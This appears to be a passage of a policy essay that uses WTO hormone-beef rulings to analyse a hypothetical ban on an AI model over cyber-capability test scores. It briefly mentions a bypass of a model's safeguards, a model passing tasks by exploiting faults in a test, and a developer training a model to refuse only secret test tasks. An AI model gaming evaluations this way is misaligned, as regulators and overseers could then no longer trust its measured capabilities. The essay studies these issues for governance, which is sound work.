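### Two scores for one model

Chance explains some of the gap. If each run is independent of the others, the 95 percent margin of error for each score is:

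27 percent: 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 300) = 0.050, or about 5 points

18 percent: 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 300) = 0.043, or about 4 points

The importer's range of 22 to 32 percent is entirely above the 20 percent threshold, while the exporter's range of 14 to 22 percent includes it. Even if the model's true rate in the exporter's test is 18 percent, a repeat of the test would reach 20 percent or more about one time in five. The exporter therefore has weaker evidence that the model belongs on the market than the importer has that it does not.

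The 9-point gap between the scores has a margin of error of √(5.0² + 4.3²), or about 6.6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points. Two laboratories with identical setups would differ by at least 9 points less than one time in a hundred. These margins assume that the tasks are independent. If many of them rely on the same kind of software flaw, the model will tend to solve or fail them together, and the margins will all be too narrow.

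Elicitation probably explains part of the gap, and a difference in computing budgets could explain most of it. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, models solved about 8 percent of the institute's cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. Eight percent of 300 tasks is 24, close to the 27-task difference between the two laboratories. The institute also points out that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. If the exporter set a low cap, it may have missed the most worrying successes.

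No computing budget is obviously the right one. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off.

The laboratories may also have counted successes differently. Suppose the model solves a task on 30 percent of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will record a success 30 percent of the time, while a laboratory that allows three attempts and accepts any success will do so 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³).

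### A method without a limit

In the beef dispute, the exporters could cite Codex limits. Here both sides could cite the Network's guidance on testing, but it sets no limit, so there is no international standard to judge the ban against. The exporter could still demand the importer's reasons, because Article 5.8 of the WTO's SPS Agreement allows this even where no standard exists.

The relevant evidence at this stage is whether each laboratory followed the common method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to compare their results with the developer's and other published scores, and to investigate substantial discrepancies. An importer that announced 27 percent without investigating the discrepancy with the 18 percent result would have a weak case. An exporter that had capped the budget to save money would have a stronger case than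 it should, because the Network has not decided whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

Even if an international standard barred models that score 25 percent or more, this model would still fail in one laboratory and pass in the other.

### From solved tasks to a risk

The importer has shown that the model can complete 81 hacking tasks, but not what harm this could cause to people in the importing country. The EU lost the first hormone case over a similar gap in its evidence. A benchmark result measures risk even less precisely than it measures capability, and AISI itself warns against reading any single result as a precise measure of capability, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports.

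*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The importer's assessment would therefore need to cover what happens outside the test. It might examine how many of the 81 tasks involve flaws like those in the software its banks and hospitals run, who could use the model, and whether those people could do the same damage with tools they already have. It would not need to show that an attack is likely, because the SPS Agreement requires only an evaluation of the potential for harm.

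Righetti recommends designing tests whose results would be enough to persuade policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A similar trial for hacking would be much safer. Researchers could give 50 moderately skilled programmers the disputed model and another 50 only the tools already on sale, then count how many in each group break into a replica of a bank's network. If 15 succeeded with the model and 4 without it, the importer would have far better evidence than a score of 27 percent.

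### When most laboratories disagree

Suppose three more institutes test the model and get scores between 16 and 19 percent, making the importer's 27 percent a minority result. Under the 2008 hormone ruling, the ban could still stand if the 27 percent result comes from a qualified source using rigorous methods and the importer's conclusions follow from it.

A minority finding of this kind is easier to defend than one in toxicology. A complete record of a successful attack shows that the model can carry it out, and failed attempts elsewhere do not refute that. The exporter would have to show that 22 of the 81 successes were not genuine, for example because the model found the answers online or exploited a fault in the test. That would leave 59 successes out of 300, or 19.7 percent.

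The full logs would therefore decide this test. If the importer refused to let the tribunal's experts read them, it should lose.

### Risks the importer already accepts

To check for consistency, a tribunal would want scores for every comparable model on the importer's market, measured by the same laboratory with the same setup. If a domestic model scored 24 percent and stayed on sale, the importer would have to explain why.

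The closest real example is the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although that was an export control and it hurt an American company. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic then found the same ability in eight other models, including older ones of its own, two from OpenAI and one from Moonshot. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, so a tribunal would want someone else to repeat the test. If Anthropic was right, the order was inconsistent, but haste is a more plausible explanation than protectionism.

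The importer in the invented case would have some room for inconsistency. In the first hormone case, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that governments often set levels of protection ad hoc, as risks arise, and it did not require perfect consistency. The government might therefore let an older model stay on sale until it had tested it. Since the SPS Agreement treats risks people take voluntarily as a special case, a country could by analogy be stricter about a model that endangers other people's bank accounts than about one that endangers only its users.

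### A filter in place of a ban

The exporter's best argument may be that a milder measure would protect the importer just as well.

The United States found such a measure within weeks. It lifted its controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* (The Decoder) explains that Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the requests that caused the concern, although the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went back only to a select group of American organizations. The exporter could propose either a filter or a limited release of this kind.

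To decide between the filter and the ban, the importer's laboratory could rerun the 300 tasks with the filter on while skilled testers try to get around it. If the score fell to 5 percent and stayed there, the ban would be hard to defend. But the filter is no alternative if people can download the model, because they can then remove it.

The tribunal should also consider how the ban affects defenders. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026) reports that dozens of cybersecurity experts asked the US government to lift its order because it had taken the best models away from people who use them to find and fix vulnerabilities. This effect is relevant because the SPS test concerns protection as well as trade. Banks that cannot use the model may leave more flaws unrepaired, so a filtered version might make the country safer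 than a ban.

### A provisional ban

An importer without a proper risk assessment could defend its ban as a provisional measure under Article 5.7. It could argue that an adequate assessment is impossible for now because nobody yet knows how success on these tasks relates to attacks on defended networks. Conflicting scores alone would not show this, since disputed evidence can still be sufficient for an assessment. The importer could then rely on its own test and on any restrictions in other countries.

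It would also have to do research. The first step would be for each laboratory to run the other's setup. If both get about 27 percent with the importer's setup and about 18 percent with the exporter's, elicitation explains the gap. If each laboratory gets its original score with both setups, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the laboratories access the model, since the companies that host a model can run it differently. Running every task five times would reduce the margin of error on the gap from 6.6 points to about 3, again assuming independence.

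This work would take weeks, so a tribunal could expect the importer to review the ban within months. The trial with programmers and a study of the country's banks would take longer.

The American order lasted only 18 days, a short time by the standards of trade law, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. An importer under the SPS Agreement would have to explain its restriction to its trading partners. In the invented case, the importer would probably lose if it defended the ban as permanent on the test score alone. It would have a reasonable chance of defending a provisional ban if it had already started the research.

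### Where the comparison with food breaks down

The beef dispute took two years to get from the American request for consultations to the Appellate Body's ruling, and zeranol did not change in that time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and later estimated that it was doubling about every four. At one doubling every four months, models would handle tasks 64 times as long by the end of a two-year case. The model in dispute would be obsolete by then, and the 300 tasks probably would be too. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of its test suites, even with a tight limit on tokens.

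Changes to a model's software can also undermine a result much sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

AI developers hold much of the evidence about their models' safety. In the dispute over the hormone MGA, the exporting governments had the safety studies but refused to share them. In a dispute over AI, neither government might have such studies. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers who grant deeper access can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An importing government could therefore have a legal duty to do research that it can't finish without a foreign company's help. A small country could keep the model off its market until the developer cooperated, but the developer might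 not mind losing such a small market.

Customs officers can turn back beef at the border, but people in the importing country may still reach a hosted model through a foreign account. A developer may also be unable to limit a restriction to the people it covers. The American order concerned foreign nationals, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

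A ban that criminals abroad can ignore also weakens the importer's legal position. If the ban barely reduces the risk, a milder measure, such as helping banks repair their software, might reduce it just as much. The importer would need evidence that many of the likely attackers are inside its borders or would struggle to get the model elsewhere.

The exporter can't properly check the importer's result without seeing the secret tasks, but a developer that saw them could train its model to refuse just those. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team examine sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. A tribunal's experts could examine the tasks this way, though the losing government might then have to accept a decision based on evidence it had never read.

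The most serious difference is that trade rules restrain only excessive caution. In 1998 the Appellate Body wrote of the "right and duty" of governments to protect their people's lives and health, but none of the SPS tests enforces the duty. If the importer had admitted the model despite its score of 27 percent, no exporter would have complained. The exporting country could also let its developers sell models without safeguards and break none of these rules. This matters less for beef than for AI, because most of the risk from beef falls on the people who eat it and not on other countries.

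### Whether to act before there is proof

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments have a legal duty to act early against the risk of human extinction from AI. It accepts that scientists disagree about the probability, but says there is general agreement that it is above zero. The precautionary principle forbids postponing action for lack of certainty when delay may have irreversible consequences. Because the paper regards this as a general principle of international law, it concludes that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI.

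The legal step is the weakest. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle had that status, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact scope is still debated. A probability above zero is also a very low threshold, which almost any new technology would meet.

Their moral argument is stronger, because the size of the harm can make up for a low probability. If AI has a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year, which would justify a lot of regulation. But if the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll falls to 800, and nobody has data that would distinguish the two probabilities.

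*Dark Speculation* (2025) examines what happens if a regulator delays AI because it greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. The paper takes no position on whether those who warn of catastrophe are right. If the technology would have cured diseases or prevented attacks, a delay has victims too, and they are as hard to count as the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened.

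People also disagree about whether AI should have to be proven safe or proven dangerous, and by whom. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy reports, found that the reports usually present AI as unavoidable and its dangers as fixable through regulation. As an alternative, it describes the precautionary principle, which would put the burden of proof on those promoting the technology. Scholefield and colleagues find a similar split among people who want to restrict dangerous models. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil think developers should provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

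In food law, both can be right at different stages. A company often needs approval before it can sell a new additive, and the SPS Agreement expressly provides for such approval systems. The burden of proof moves to the exporting government only when it challenges another country's rule at the WTO. Requiring foreign AI developers to show that a model is safe before they sell it would therefore not be unusual, if domestic developers had to do the same.

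Some opponents of early regulation worry more about competition than about proof. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects their argument that a country that slows down loses a growing advantage while its rivals use its safety research for free. It argues that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that complied and constrained the others. That is too optimistic about nuclear weapons, since the rules did not stop North Korea from building them.

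The cybersecurity experts who opposed the American order made a better argument, that it is dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason while adversaries advance. This is also an appeal to caution, so the precautionary principle alone cannot settle the matter.

Reversibility is a more useful guide. The US government lifted its order after 18 days. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for acting before there is proof is therefore strongest just before a developer releases a model for download, and weaker for a hosted model that the developer can monitor and withdraw.

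### Bans that expire

Article 5.7 sets no deadline for reviewing a provisional measure. The EU's provisional bans on five hormones were still in force six years later, when it settled with the United States. An AI agreement could set a limit, such as six months with one renewal, and allow the renewal only if the government had published its research so far and named the evidence still missing. If the developer refused access to that evidence, the time limit would be paused.

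Governments could get around a time limit on bans by banning each new version of a model and restarting the limit. To prevent this, the limit should apply to the danger the government alleges, whichever version of the model it bans. Automatic expiry is also risky for downloadable models, because a government that ran out of time would have to admit a model it could never remove. For these models, the government should have to make a reasoned decision by the deadline, and the ban should not expire automatically.

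Approvals should also expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. In the invented case, the exporter's 18 percent figure would then apply only to the budget and tools its laboratory used, and a better setup would require a new test.

Time limits are the easiest of these adaptations to introduce, because a government can write one into its own law without waiting for a treaty.

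### A roster of experts

The panel report in the second hormone case was overturned partly because of the choice of two experts, and AI is also a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that assess models or might audit developers. Many of the people best qualified to write rules for auditors would therefore also have to follow them.

Governments could agree on a list of experts before a dispute arises, which would make it harder for either side to pick friendly experts. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. The listed experts would also need clearance to see secret tasks.

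Someone who has spent two years away from frontier models would know little about the current ones, so a two-year cooling-off period, which may suit accountants, would be too strict for AI experts. It would be better to separate roles. Staff of the two laboratories in the invented case could explain their tests to the tribunal, while people with no part in either test judged them. If both governments belonged to the Network, those people could still come from its eight other member institutes, from universities, or from countries outside it. Including Chinese and Indian experts would make the roster more credible to the governments most likely to distrust the Network.

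The same principle counts against one part of the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. The treaty would have an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits and pause development when the risks are unacceptable. Institutes with both powers should not also hear the developer's appeal.

### A floor as well as a ceiling

Codex standards mainly limit how strict governments can be without giving reasons. An AI agreement could also set minimum precautions that every government must require. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty of this kind. Developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computation would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance.

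The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start such rules at different thresholds. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 10,000 times as many.

A floor and a ceiling could be far enough apart to allow for differences between laboratories' results. Suppose governments had to restrict any model that scored above 40 percent on the 300 tasks, and needed a full risk assessment to ban one that scored below 10 percent. Both scores in the invented case, including their margins of error, fall between these limits. The importer could keep its ban and the exporter could keep selling the model elsewhere, with no grounds for litigation.

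But a floor that depends on a test score would soon go out of date. Models improve so quickly that every new one might exceed 40 percent within a year or two, and governments would then have to restrict them all or ignore the rule. A floor made up of duties, similar to a food hygiene code, would last longer. Anyone who sells a model above the threshold would have to submit it to independent testing, maintain safeguards that outsiders have tried to break, and report serious incidents.

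A floor would be harder to enforce than the ceiling. Exporters complain about strict rules because they lose sales, but nobody has a comparable commercial reason to complain that another country's rules are too lax. A government whose banks had suffered an attack might complain, but it would have to trace the attack to a particular model and show that the exporting country had failed to require the agreed safeguards. The floor would matter most in the United States and China, and the United States has so far opposed that kind of international authority.
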